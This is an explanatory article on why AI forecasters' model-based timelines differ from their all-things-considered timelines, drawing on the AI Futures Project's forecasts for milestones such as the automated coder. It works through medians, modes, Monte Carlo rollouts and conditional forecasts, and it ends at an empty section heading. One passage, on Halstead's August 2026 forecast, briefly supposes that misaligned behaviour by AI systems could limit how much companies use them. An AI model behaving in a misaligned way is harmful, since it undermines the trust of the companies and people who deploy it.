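# Gaps between a forecaster's model-based timeline and their all-things-considered timeline

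## What model-based and all-things-considered timelines are

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing all the programming work at the company that built it. Because the date is uncertain, a careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over dates, such as some chance by the end of 2028, a larger chance by the end of 2035, and perhaps some chance of never. Many forecasters build a quantitative model, a set of equations that turns measured trends and estimated quantities into such a distribution. The distribution the model produces from the forecaster's own estimates is their model-based timeline. Their all-things-considered timeline is the distribution they believe after weighing the model's output together with everything else they know.

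The two timelines can differ by years. The difference is the gap, which is "later" when the all-things-considered median falls after the model's and "earlier" when it falls before. The gap is easiest to see in the work of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes both timelines for its forecasters and revises them every few months. The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over a few years.

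### Reading a distribution over dates

In this invented example, someone runs a model 100 times, changing the assumptions somewhat each time, and records the year the milestone arrives in each run.

| Year of arrival | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034–2040 | after 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 4 | 20 | 18 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 10 |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028. The median is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving. It arrives by the end of 2029 in 42 runs and by the end of 2030 in 55, so the median falls during 2030. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the runs, which gives 2028 to 2040. Forecasters rarely quote an average date, because a few runs in which the milestone never arrives would make it infinite.

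Timelines are usually lopsided because the milestone cannot arrive before today but can arrive very late. The long tail of late dates makes the median later than the mode, which is how people could write a scenario set in 2027 while having medians after 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's authors, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 during the writing, while 2027 remained his most likely year.

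*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives three forecasts for full coding automation. Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. Kokotajlo's three dates were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030, and Brendan Halstead's were January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050. Their 10% dates fall within five months of one another, while their 90% dates span four decades. Their medians differ by only about two years, so comparing medians alone would miss the much larger disagreement about what happens if progress is slower than expected.

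### The milestones

A date means little until the forecaster has said what is supposed to arrive. Three milestones recur in the AI Futures Project's work.

The superhuman coder (SC) was the milestone of the group's 2025 forecasts. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Specifically, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The definition covers writing and running experiments, but not deciding which experiments are worth doing.

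The automated coder (AC) replaced it as the headline milestone at the end of 2025 and is somewhat weaker. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is a far broader milestone, requiring an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group labels TED-AI "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in its charts.

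The group places the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) between AC and TED-AI. A SAR is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that SAR would probably arrive during 2027, but their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. These forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately and substantially slowing development. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made all its forecasts on the assumption that work goes as fast as is technically feasible.

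### How a model produces a timeline

Many recent timeline models start from time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures time horizon by timing people on tasks and giving AIs the same tasks.

An invented example shows the mechanics. In January 2027 the best AI has a time horizon of one day. The forecaster judges that the milestone requires a horizon of 128 days. Going from 1 to 128 takes seven doublings, since 2 multiplied by itself seven times is 128. If the horizon doubles every four months, the milestone is 28 months off and arrives in May 2029. At seven months per doubling it is 49 months off, in February 2031. In general

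months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon).

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long, which may not be true. An AI that can manage a one-month project may need little more to manage a two-month one. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the seven doublings take about 21 months in all. If each takes 10% more, they take about 38. The threshold is equally debatable. A forecaster who thinks the milestone needs 1,024 days must add three more doublings, which take another year at a steady four months each.

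Nobody knows the right value for any of these quantities, so the forecaster chooses a distribution for each one, such as one with an 80% interval of three to nine months for the doubling time. In each rollout, which represents one possible future, a computer draws a random value from each distribution and calculates the arrival date. Repeating this thousands of times is a Monte Carlo simulation, and the distribution of the resulting dates is the model-based timeline.

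The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two models started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, which METR had measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It used a median doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon that SC requires was ten years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. At 2,000 working hours per year, Lifland's threshold is a little over 16 doublings away and Jurkovic's is about ten. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, it would take six years to reach Lifland's threshold and under four to reach Jurkovic's.

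Lifland gave a 45% chance to doublings that each take the same time, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, any number of doublings takes less than 45 months in total, so the horizon passes any finite threshold, even 1,200 years, within that time. A large error in the threshold therefore changes the forecast much less if doubling times shrink than if they stay constant. The simulation also shortened the wait to allow for AI speeding up AI research, added a few months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies hold stronger models than they release. Lifland's median was 2027, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039.

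The growth assumption matters as much in the group's later and larger model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that the parameter controlling whether doublings get easier could move that model's forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizon. It tracks the share of AI research and development that AI can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve as the best systems gain effective computing power. As before, each simulation run draws the parameters at random, and the forecast is based on when the runs reach a threshold, in this case 99% of the work. The median is late 2032.

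A model-based timeline depends on judgment even before anyone adjusts it. Lifland and Jurkovic got different timelines from the same equations because each supplied their own thresholds and probabilities. In a disclaimer they added in December 2025, they wrote that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Both of a forecaster's timelines are therefore partly subjective, and the gap between them comes from the judgments the forecaster has not put through the equations.

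### Two meanings of "all things considered"

In timelines reports, "all-things-considered" usually means that the forecaster has adjusted for what the model omits. Lifland and Jurkovic describe their final forecast as "adjusting for factors outside these models", and mention geopolitics and macroeconomics among the possible influences. A war or a recession can delay an AI milestone, but their equations have no term for either.

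In an older use of the phrase, an all-things-considered belief is one that takes account of what other people believe. Its opposite is an independent impression, which is what a person would believe if they gave no weight to the mere fact that others disagree. If a colleague points out a flaw in a benchmark and the forecaster sees the flaw too, the forecaster's independent impression changes. If the colleague says only "I expect 2035" and the forecaster moves towards 2035 out of respect for the colleague, that is deference, and the independent impression stays the same.

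The term "independent impression" came out of a blog discussion. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Independent impression*, Rolf Nelson complained in a comment on *Overcoming Bias* that there was no accepted term for "the opinion of each person, before they factored in the opinions of the others". *Naming beliefs* (Finney, 2008) argued that this kind of belief is the more helpful one to know, and asked readers for a name. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression", while Robin Hanson preferred "independent belief" or "first impression". In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed that people keep such impressions explicitly separate from their beliefs. Hanson liked the proposal but doubted that the distinction was sharp. He asked who has an impression and who has a belief if one person has just looked up a fact in an encyclopedia and another dimly recalls doing so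 years ago. The idea was then mostly unused until about 2017, when Katja Grace applied it in several posts and Gregory Lewis arrived at the same distinction, which he called "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

People who use the distinction tend to keep track of both beliefs, say which one they are reporting, and act on the all-things-considered one. Reporting the independent impression helps prevent the false agreement that a group can drift into when everyone shares only a view already blended with everyone else's.

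In published forecasts, the split between the model and the adjustments to it does not match the split between a forecaster's independent impression and their deference to others. An adjustment for a possible shortage of training data is made outside the model but involves no deference, and a model can include deference as a parameter.

Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast is a clear example of this. It used a simple extrapolation of coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. He estimated uplift at 2x now and 20x at AC, and assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially, so it has to rise from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, corrected for an unusually strong model, suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. He used five months because, as Lifland and colleagues explain, he was partly deferring to Lifland and another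 researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer. With five months, the extrapolation reaches AC in May 2028, about half a year later than it would with 3.5. Because the model's output already includes this deference, comparing it with his final forecast would not reveal the half-year difference.

The AI Futures Project also openly defers to others' views. In its April 2026 update, it gave some weight to the fact that certain respected researchers at AI companies expected automated AI research sooner than it did. The group reasoned that if nobody at those companies had expected AC by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some did was evidence in its favor. The group gave this evidence only a little weight because many other researchers expected a longer wait.

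### Why build a model and then not fully trust it

The AI Futures Project has never claimed to believe its model completely. When it released the current model at the end of 2025, it said that the model leaves things out and that only some of the parameter values are based on data, while the others are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo did not trust the model much even on timelines, but he used it because he trusted no other single method more.

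The group argues for modelling partly because there is no expert consensus to rely on, and most experts do not seem to have thought hard about the question. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone. Forecasters therefore have to form their own view from dozens of considerations about computing power, research staff, benchmarks and bottlenecks, which the group finds hard to combine without a quantitative framework. Equations also make the assumptions explicit, so a reader who thinks the doubling time is wrong can change it and see how the forecast changes, which is impossible with a hunch. Modelling shows which disagreements affect the date and so deserve the most argument, and it gives forecasters a way to incorporate new data. The group's best guess is also that extrapolating quantitative trends has a better record than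 intuition alone.

Modelling has changed the modellers' minds. Between the group's 2025 and late-2025 models, the forecast for full coding automation moved back by roughly three to five years, mainly because of a better treatment of how AI speeds up AI research. This was a larger shift than new evidence had caused. The modellers learned something they had not seen by intuition, but they also learned that their previous model, which they had built with care, had been off by years. Kwa takes a similar attitude to his smaller model. He puts little weight on its exact dates because he did not think much about the exact parameter values, but he does conclude more broadly that very powerful AI is likely by the mid-2030s unless progress stalls or someone slows it.

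A forecaster in this position often publishes two numbers. In April 2025, Lifland's two models gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, and Lifland and Jurkovic listed his all-things-considered median as 2030. The extra two or three years might be an error, made because he was reluctant to accept what his assumptions implied, or they might reflect information about the world that the models left out.

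## Apparent gaps from comparing different quantities

Two forecasts can differ by years without any disagreement, because one gives a most likely year and the other a median, or because they concern different milestones. Such a difference is not evidence of how much a forecaster trusts a model, so readers need to correct for it before they can interpret the rest of the gap.

### Mode against median

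In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* forecast had moved later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* contrasted the original date of 2027, which it correctly called the most likely year for automated coding, with a new date in the 2030s, and gave 2034 for superintelligence. Later that month, the AI Futures Project wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Independent, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the mode of the old forecast with a single run of the new model, with every parameter set to its median. The group added that the newspapers had presented this run as Kokotajlo's view. The run was the default display on the project's website, and a note in the corner of the page explained that the parameters were Lifland's.

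*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a column by Isshiki (一色) on a Japanese technology site, gives the new model's headline dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The two dates for coding come from forecasts that differ in almost every respect.

| | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coding | 2027 | May 2031 |
| Whose forecast | all the scenario's authors | Lifland |
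| Milestone | superhuman coder | automated coder |
| Statistic | most likely year | one run at median parameters |
| Kind of forecast | the authors' beliefs | a model's output |

The forecasters had changed their minds, though not by the amount these dates suggest. Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was early 2028 when the scenario came out, and his median for the automated coder at the start of 2026 was late 2029, less than two years later. His median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, while Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. The four-year gap between 2027 and May 2031 is close to the shift in Lifland's AGI median, mostly by coincidence, and about double the shift in Kokotajlo's coding median. The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new mode. It has since switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's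 parameters.

Readers confused different people's forecasts as well as different statistics. *comments on ai 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that the scenario's authors did not believe their own title, because they gave medians of 2028, 2030 or 2033. One of the authors replied that the 2033 came from outside forecasters at the company FutureSearch and the 2028 from Jurkovic, none of whom wrote the scenario. Each of the scenario's writers had a mode of roughly 2027 and gave at least about a 20% chance of a superhuman coder by then, and Kokotajlo put that chance at nearly 50%. The author who replied also conceded that the team should perhaps have set the story later.

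The mode can also shift a lot when only a few runs change. In the invented set of 100 runs, 20 reach the milestone in 2028 and 18 in 2029. If two runs slip from 2028 to 2029, the mode moves by a full year, but the median stays the same because only 42 runs arrive by the end of 2029 either way.

### Every parameter at its median

Modellers often display a single run with median parameters because one trajectory is easy to draw and explain. That run's end date usually differs from the median end date across all the rollouts.

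Suppose a milestone requires two stages, one after the other. Each stage's length follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 2 years and an 80% interval from half a year to 8 years, so a stage is as likely to take at most a quarter of its median length as at least four times that length. If both stages take their median length, the milestone arrives after 4 years. But in a Monte Carlo simulation that draws the two lengths independently, the median arrival time is close to 5 years, and only about 39% of runs reach the milestone within 4 years.

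This is because a stage can run late by much more than it can finish early. A stage that takes a quarter of its median time finishes a year and a half early, while one that takes four times its median finishes six years late. A rollout with one of each takes 8.5 years. Both stages beat their medians in 25% of rollouts, which therefore finish in under 4 years, and both overrun in another 25%. The other 50% have one fast stage and one slow one, and most of these take longer than 4 years. Those that finish sooner make up only about 14% of all rollouts.

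A short proof shows why the median can't fall below 4 here. Let the stages take 2a and 2b years, and pair each rollout with its equally likely mirror image, in which they take 2/a and 2/b. The two totals multiply to at least 16:

(2a + 2b) × (2/a + 2/b) ≥ 16.

They can't both be under 4, so at least half of all rollouts take 4 years or more.

The discrepancy depends on the stages' lengths varying separately. The median run and the median of the rollouts agree if only one length is uncertain, or if the two lengths are perfectly correlated, so that a slow first stage always comes with an equally slow second one.

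The more complex of Lifland and Jurkovic's two models has this structure, with seven gaps that AIs must cross in sequence after mastering a benchmark of AI research tasks. Lifland's median lengths for the gaps were 18, 3, 6, 1.4, 1.7, 6.9 and 5.5 months at the 2024 pace of progress, which add up to 42.5 months. The median of the simulated totals should be longer than that, but by less than if the gaps were independent. This is because the forecasters assumed the lengths were positively correlated, reasoning that if one capability proves hard to achieve, the others probably will too.

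The problem is worse when a scenario uses the most likely length for each step. Each invented stage has a median of two years but a mode of only about seven and a half months. Two stages of that modal length take 15 months, while the simulated median for both together is five years.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose there are two independent routes to the milestone, each with a median of 4 years and an 80% interval from 1 to 16, and the milestone arrives when the first one finishes. The run with median parameters gives 4 years. But both routes take longer than that in only 25% of rollouts, so the simulated median is lower, at about 2.2 years.

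Lifland's forecast seems to have had a discrepancy in this direction. In the AI Futures Project's post introducing its new model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), the median of his rollouts for the automated coder was late 2030, about half a year before the May 2031 date that Isshiki reported. Feedback may be part of the cause, since when AI speeds up research early in a rollout, the resulting progress speeds it up further.

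Some parameters have no useful middle value. In the simpler 2025 model, the time horizon's doublings either keep a steady pace or accelerate. With every other parameter at its median, the superhuman coder arrives in September 2028 under steady doubling and in January 2027 under accelerating doubling. The new model's median run gives December 2031, which is 3.25 or 5 years later, depending on which old run is used. The AI Futures Project used the larger figure because the new model's median parameters also make the doublings accelerate.

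That was a reasonable use of single runs, because it compared one median-parameter run with another. It let the group attribute the five years to particular changes, which is much harder to do with a distribution of dates. The group attributed about two years to a smaller effect from AI-assisted research before full coding automation, and about one year each to new parameter estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments need.

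The difference can be small. For one simple extrapolation in their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues dated the superhuman AI researcher to either July or September 2027, depending on whether they accounted for uncertainty in the parameters. If they had reported a two-month adjustment based on judgment, this choice alone could have hidden the adjustment or made it look twice as large.

### Different milestones

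The switch from the superhuman coder to the easier automated coder makes forecasts from before and after it hard to compare. With Lifland's median parameters, the new model predicts the automated coder in May 2031 and the superhuman coder in December 2031. A forecaster who changed only the milestone would appear to have moved about seven months earlier. For the same reason, Kokotajlo's real shift on coding was probably somewhat larger than his two medians suggest.

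Comparing different milestones can reverse the sign of a gap. In January 2026, Lifland's model put the automated coder in late 2030, and his all-things-considered median for AGI was January 2035. Comparing those two dates would suggest that he expected everything four years later than his model predicted. In fact, he expected the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model predicted, but TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model's takeoff was too slow.

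Forecasts that use the same word can be about different events. The AI Futures Project's record of Kokotajlo's medians for AGI goes back to 2018. The November 2020 entry is his date for a "point of no return", and the November 2023 entry is his date for AI that can automate 99% of fully remote jobs. On a graph, these look like one person's changing opinion about one event, but some of the movement may come from changes in the definition.

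The wording of a question can change a forecast more than most adjustments a forecaster makes. In the 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. These dates are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks. Answers also varied greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability.

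### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast applies only if some stated assumption is true. An unconditional forecast covers every way the future might go, including wars, recessions and laws that stop companies from training new models. Most models leave out such events, so their output is conditional even when nobody labels it that way.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows AI development down, and a 10% chance if somebody does. They think a slowdown is 20% likely. Their unconditional probability is

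0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%.

The forecaster holds both the 70% and the 58% without having adjusted anything or distrusted any model. If they raise the chance of a slowdown to 40%, the unconditional figure drops to 46% and their unconditional median moves past 2030, although their view of the technology has not changed.

Medians shift in the same way. With a 20% chance of a slowdown, the unconditional probability reaches 50% when the probability is 60% given no slowdown and 10% given a slowdown. If the no-slowdown distribution has a long tail of late dates, getting from 50% to 60% can take a year or more.

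The AI Futures Project mixed conditional and unconditional forecasts for more than a year. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that their April 2025 forecast assumed no large-scale catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no government or self-imposed slowdown, and no significant disruption to supply chains. Yet in the same document they described the all-things-considered row as allowing for geopolitics and macroeconomics. The two statements are partly compatible. The final forecast could allow for a recession that sharply reduced investment, because the assumptions don't exclude one. But they do exclude a war that cut off the supply of chips, so a reader couldn't tell whether the final forecast allowed for that.

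In January 2026 the group defined its all-things-considered forecasts as forecasts of what will happen in the world, which sounds unconditional. In August Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had not been clear. Their supporting documents implied that the forecasts were adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but in practice they had not thought much about the question, and some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. They made the August forecasts conditional on progress at the technically feasible pace, because they considered that more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown were. Part of any change from their earlier forecasts could therefore come from the new assumption.

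By November the condition was "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which may differ from the August condition. *comments on ai 2027* had argued that AI companies could run short of investors' money around 2027, and that on some plausible financial models this would push AGI from 2028 into the mid-2030s or later. Such a shortage would slow the work without anyone choosing to slow it, so it would break the August condition but arguably not the November one.

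Two people can also appear to disagree because their forecasts are of different quantities. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disputed the group's November forecast and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He attached no condition to that figure, though he also noted that a pause would lengthen timelines. For example, if he thought the chance was 55% without a slowdown, and saw a 15% chance of a slowdown that rules the milestone out for 2027, his unconditional figure would be about 47%. He may well disagree with the group about the technology too, but we can't infer that from the two headline figures.

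Forecasters also condition their models on evidence. In November, Lifland and colleagues kept only the rollouts in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was their reading of a new METR estimate. The median date for the superhuman AI researcher in those rollouts was February 2027. It moved later when they also required the factor to have been 1.2 in May. These medians assume that the estimates are right, so a forecaster who doubts METR's figure should expect a later date even if they accept every equation in the model.

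### Matching two forecasts

Before interpreting a difference between a model's output and a forecaster's belief, it helps to check the following.

- Both forecasts use the same person's estimates and date from about the same time.
- The milestones match by definition as well as by name.
- Both dates are medians of full distributions. If one is a mode or a single run, look for the median of the rollouts.
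- Both make the same assumptions about slowdowns, catastrophes and funding. If only one is conditional, convert it with an explicit probability for the condition.
- The dates are precise enough for the comparison. The AI Futures Project's own record treats a bare "2030" as the middle of 2030, so a difference of half a year may be rounding.

By the standards of this list, Lifland's April 2025 forecasts are largely comparable. He gave the two model dates and the final date in the same month, and all three are medians of full distributions for the arrival of the superhuman coder. The dates are rounded to whole years, and it is unclear what they assume about slowdowns. But when he later explained why his final date was later than the model dates, he didn't mention slowdowns. He said that the model might rest on a confusion or leave out factors, and that other methods seemed to point to later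 dates.

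## Adjustments for what the model leaves out

Most real gaps arise because the forecaster knows of something the model omits that affects the date. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic gave median dates for the arrival of the superhuman coder from each of their two models, then final medians that also accounted for factors outside the models. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch did the same using the more complex model.

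| Forecaster | Simpler model | More complex model | All-things-considered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2 to 3 years later |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year later |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year later |

Every forecaster's all-things-considered timeline was later than their model-based one. Their 10% dates also moved later by a year, so they shifted the whole distribution rather than just adding a tail of late dates.

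Rounding makes Lifland's gap look larger than it was. His models' medians were August 2027 and December 2028, and he gave significantly more weight to the second, which came from the more complex model. If his all-things-considered estimate of 2030 means the middle of the year, it was about a year and a half later than the median of the model he preferred.

FutureSearch had the latest dates but only a one-year gap between its model-based and all-things-considered timelines, because its forecasters had already put much of their doubt into the parameters. Their median lengths for the model's seven gaps in AI ability add up to about 75 months, against 42.5 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic. These estimates partly reflect a concern that AIs might need synthetic data (training material that AIs generate) to learn to work on very large codebases, and that producing it could be extremely hard. Lifland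 also allowed for a shortage of data, but only after running his model, so this adjustment widened the gap between his two timelines.

Forecasters can also move a factor into the model once they understand it. In May 2025 Lifland revised both models, and their medians moved to February 2029 and March 2030. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement in software tends to take more research than the last. This alone added 13 months to the simpler model's median and 8 months to the more complex model's. The more complex model now roughly matched the final forecast he had published in April.

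By July he had also moved the median of his final forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, which he attributed to the corrected models and to evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. If his April adjustment already included an allowance for factors like diminishing returns, some of this second change was double-counting. The full change would still make sense if finding one omission gave him reason to expect more.

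### Slower to full coding automation, faster afterwards

From December 2025 the forecasters used the AI Futures Project's new model and published adjustments for several milestones.

| Forecast | Milestone | Model median | All-things-considered median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | AC | late 2030 | mid 2032 | 1.5 years later |
| Lifland, January 2026 | TED-AI | mid 2036 | January 2035 | 1.5 years earlier |
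| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | AC | 2029 | 2030 | 1 year later |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | SAR | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year later |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AC | December 2027 | November 2027 | 1 month earlier |

The model medians of mid 2036 and December 2027 follow from the final medians and the stated gaps. Kokotajlo rounded his December median for AC to 2030, and the group's later posts give it as late 2029.

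Lifland moved AC later partly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and partly because it has no separate term for training data, which amounts to assuming that data improves in proportion to algorithms. He thought data could be more or less of a constraint than that, but guessed that modelling it would make timelines a bit longer, at least if companies can't fully rely on synthetic data. Since he expected only "a bit" from data, unknown mistakes probably account for most of the year and a half he added. He also moved his 90% date from 2062 to 2085.

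He adjusted his takeoff forecast in the opposite direction. With his parameters, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of AC and a 43% chance that it would within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model omits the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy.

The model's equations show why this omission matters. In simplified form, they are

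dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R and E = C × S.

S is software efficiency, or how much the company gets out of a given amount of computing power. R is research effort, β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, C is the computing power used for training, and E is effective compute, which determines what the AIs can do. Dividing the first equation by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency, R/S^β.

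Research effort, R, depends partly on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Suppose each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste. If everything else stays fixed, R rises in proportion to S^m, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(m−β). Software progress then speeds up if m is greater than β and slows down if m is smaller. With Lifland's parameters, m is greater than β in 38% of rollouts.

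In the other 62%, takeoff depends much more on C, which follows a path the forecasters set in advance. However capable the simulated AIs become, they never design a better chip or build a factory faster. This is a reasonable simplification before AC, when AIs can't do much of that work, but a poor one afterwards.

Lifland's changes fit this explanation. He added only 4 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff of under a year, but 13 to that of a takeoff of one to three years, because hardware takes longer to improve than software. He also expected companies with abundant AI labour to shift towards research that needs fewer large experiments. He thought the reasons for a faster takeoff outweighed the possibility that unknown bottlenecks would slow it.

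Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment to his own takeoff forecast. He also questioned the model's tendency to pair early AC dates with fast takeoffs, because if AC arrives late, companies will have accumulated so much computing power that takeoff might be extremely fast.

### How the sign reverses

Lifland's two adjustments together explain how his January 2026 forecast could be later than the model for AC and earlier for TED-AI. The gap at the second milestone equals the gap at the first plus the change in the time between them:

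gap at TED-AI = gap at AC + (his interval − the model's interval).

The model's medians for AC and TED-AI were about 5.5 years apart, while his were about 2.5 years apart. His AC median was 1.5 years later than the model's, but because his gap was 3 years shorter, his TED-AI median was 1.5 years earlier.

This is consistent because the omitted factors operate at different times. A shortage of training data can delay the first AI that automates coding, while AI-run chip factories can speed up only the progress after that. Somewhere between the two milestones, the adjustments cancel out and his forecast matches the model's. A reader who saw only his forecast for that point might think he had accepted the model's output unchanged.

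### Weighing several considerations at once

Kokotajlo's December forecast is harder to break down. He began by saying that he did not immediately know whether his forecast should be earlier or later than the model's.

His intuition and private information both suggested an earlier date. He felt AC could not be more than five years away, given how much AI coding had improved in the previous year. But he thought his intuition was more likely to be wrong than the model, so he gave it only some weight. The model's median of 2029 was already less than five years away, so his intuition mainly made him doubt the rollouts in which AC arrives well after 2030. He did not publish the private information. He expected to revise his forecast within a few months as he learned more.

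His doubts about METR's time-horizon trend were mostly reasons to expect a later date. His parameters made each doubling faster than the last. When he assumed a constant doubling time instead, the date for AC moved from 2029 to 2034. With a constant doubling time of about four months, the faster pace seen in recent models, the date was 2030.

He also suspected that the faster pace was temporary. From 2024, companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which an AI attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If reinforcement learning's share of training compute rises from 5% to 50%, it gets ten times as much compute even if the total doesn't grow. After that, its share can at most double, so a trend measured during the expansion would be too steep to extrapolate.

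He used revenue as a rough check that did not depend on time horizons. Leading AI companies had about $20 billion in annual revenue, growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would grow 5,000-fold in six years, reaching $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. He trusted this method less than the model, partly because revenue growth usually slows, but he gave it some weight.

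Two weaknesses of current AI also seemed important to him. AIs do not keep learning on the job as people do, and they need much more data to learn the same thing. He was not sure companies had to fix either weakness before AI could dramatically speed up research. Companies might get around both by regularly retraining their models on the experience of all their deployed agents.

In the end he moved the model's dates one year later, mentioning a general wish to err on the side of caution. He also widened the distribution in both directions, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He did not say how many months each consideration was worth, so a reader who rejects one can't work out what the forecast would have been without it.

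In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project accounted for most of the new evidence by changing the model's inputs. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought AC required from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His final median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid 2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved earlier by about a year and a half.

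### Why Kokotajlo's gap nearly disappeared

In August 2026, Kokotajlo set his AC date only one month earlier than the model's. His adjustment had changed mainly because the model now included factors he had previously weighed separately. In December he had said that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if good data existed, and he had used revenue as an outside check. By August, Lifland and colleagues had added both to the model as alternatives to time horizon, and each forecaster chose how much weight to give the three methods.

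With his parameters, all three methods gave nearly the same date for AC. This agreement made him slightly more confident and gave him little reason to move the median. The one-month change came from comparing real events with the *AI 2027* scenario. He estimated that progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which implied AC in mid 2027. A speed of 60% would have implied early 2028.

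The forecasters had also made some adjustments through the model's parameters. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected this to slow and used median current growth rates of five- to sevenfold. If AC required a 100-fold increase in revenue, it would take two years at tenfold growth and nearly 2.6 years at sixfold, so a choice of parameter can delay AC by about seven months without adding to the gap. By then, the model also included Kokotajlo's allowance for other researchers' slower estimates of coding uplift.

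A gap can also be small because the forecaster chose parameters that reproduce what they already believed. The group acknowledged that this might have happened unconsciously, although its members tried not to look at the results while choosing. The agreement between Kokotajlo's three methods is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three people working independently had set the parameters.

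In August, Lifland again moved AC later, for the same two reasons as in December, and again made takeoff faster because of hardware and economic automation. Halstead, who was publishing his first forecast with the group, listed omitted factors in both directions. He saw reasons for an earlier AC in recent tests suggesting that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts' research taste on some tasks, and in his expectation of more investment in AI than the model's inputs implied. His reasons for a later AC were unknown problems and the possibility that poor judgment or misaligned behaviour would limit how much companies could use their AIs. Overall, he moved AC later.

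### The November 2026 forecasts

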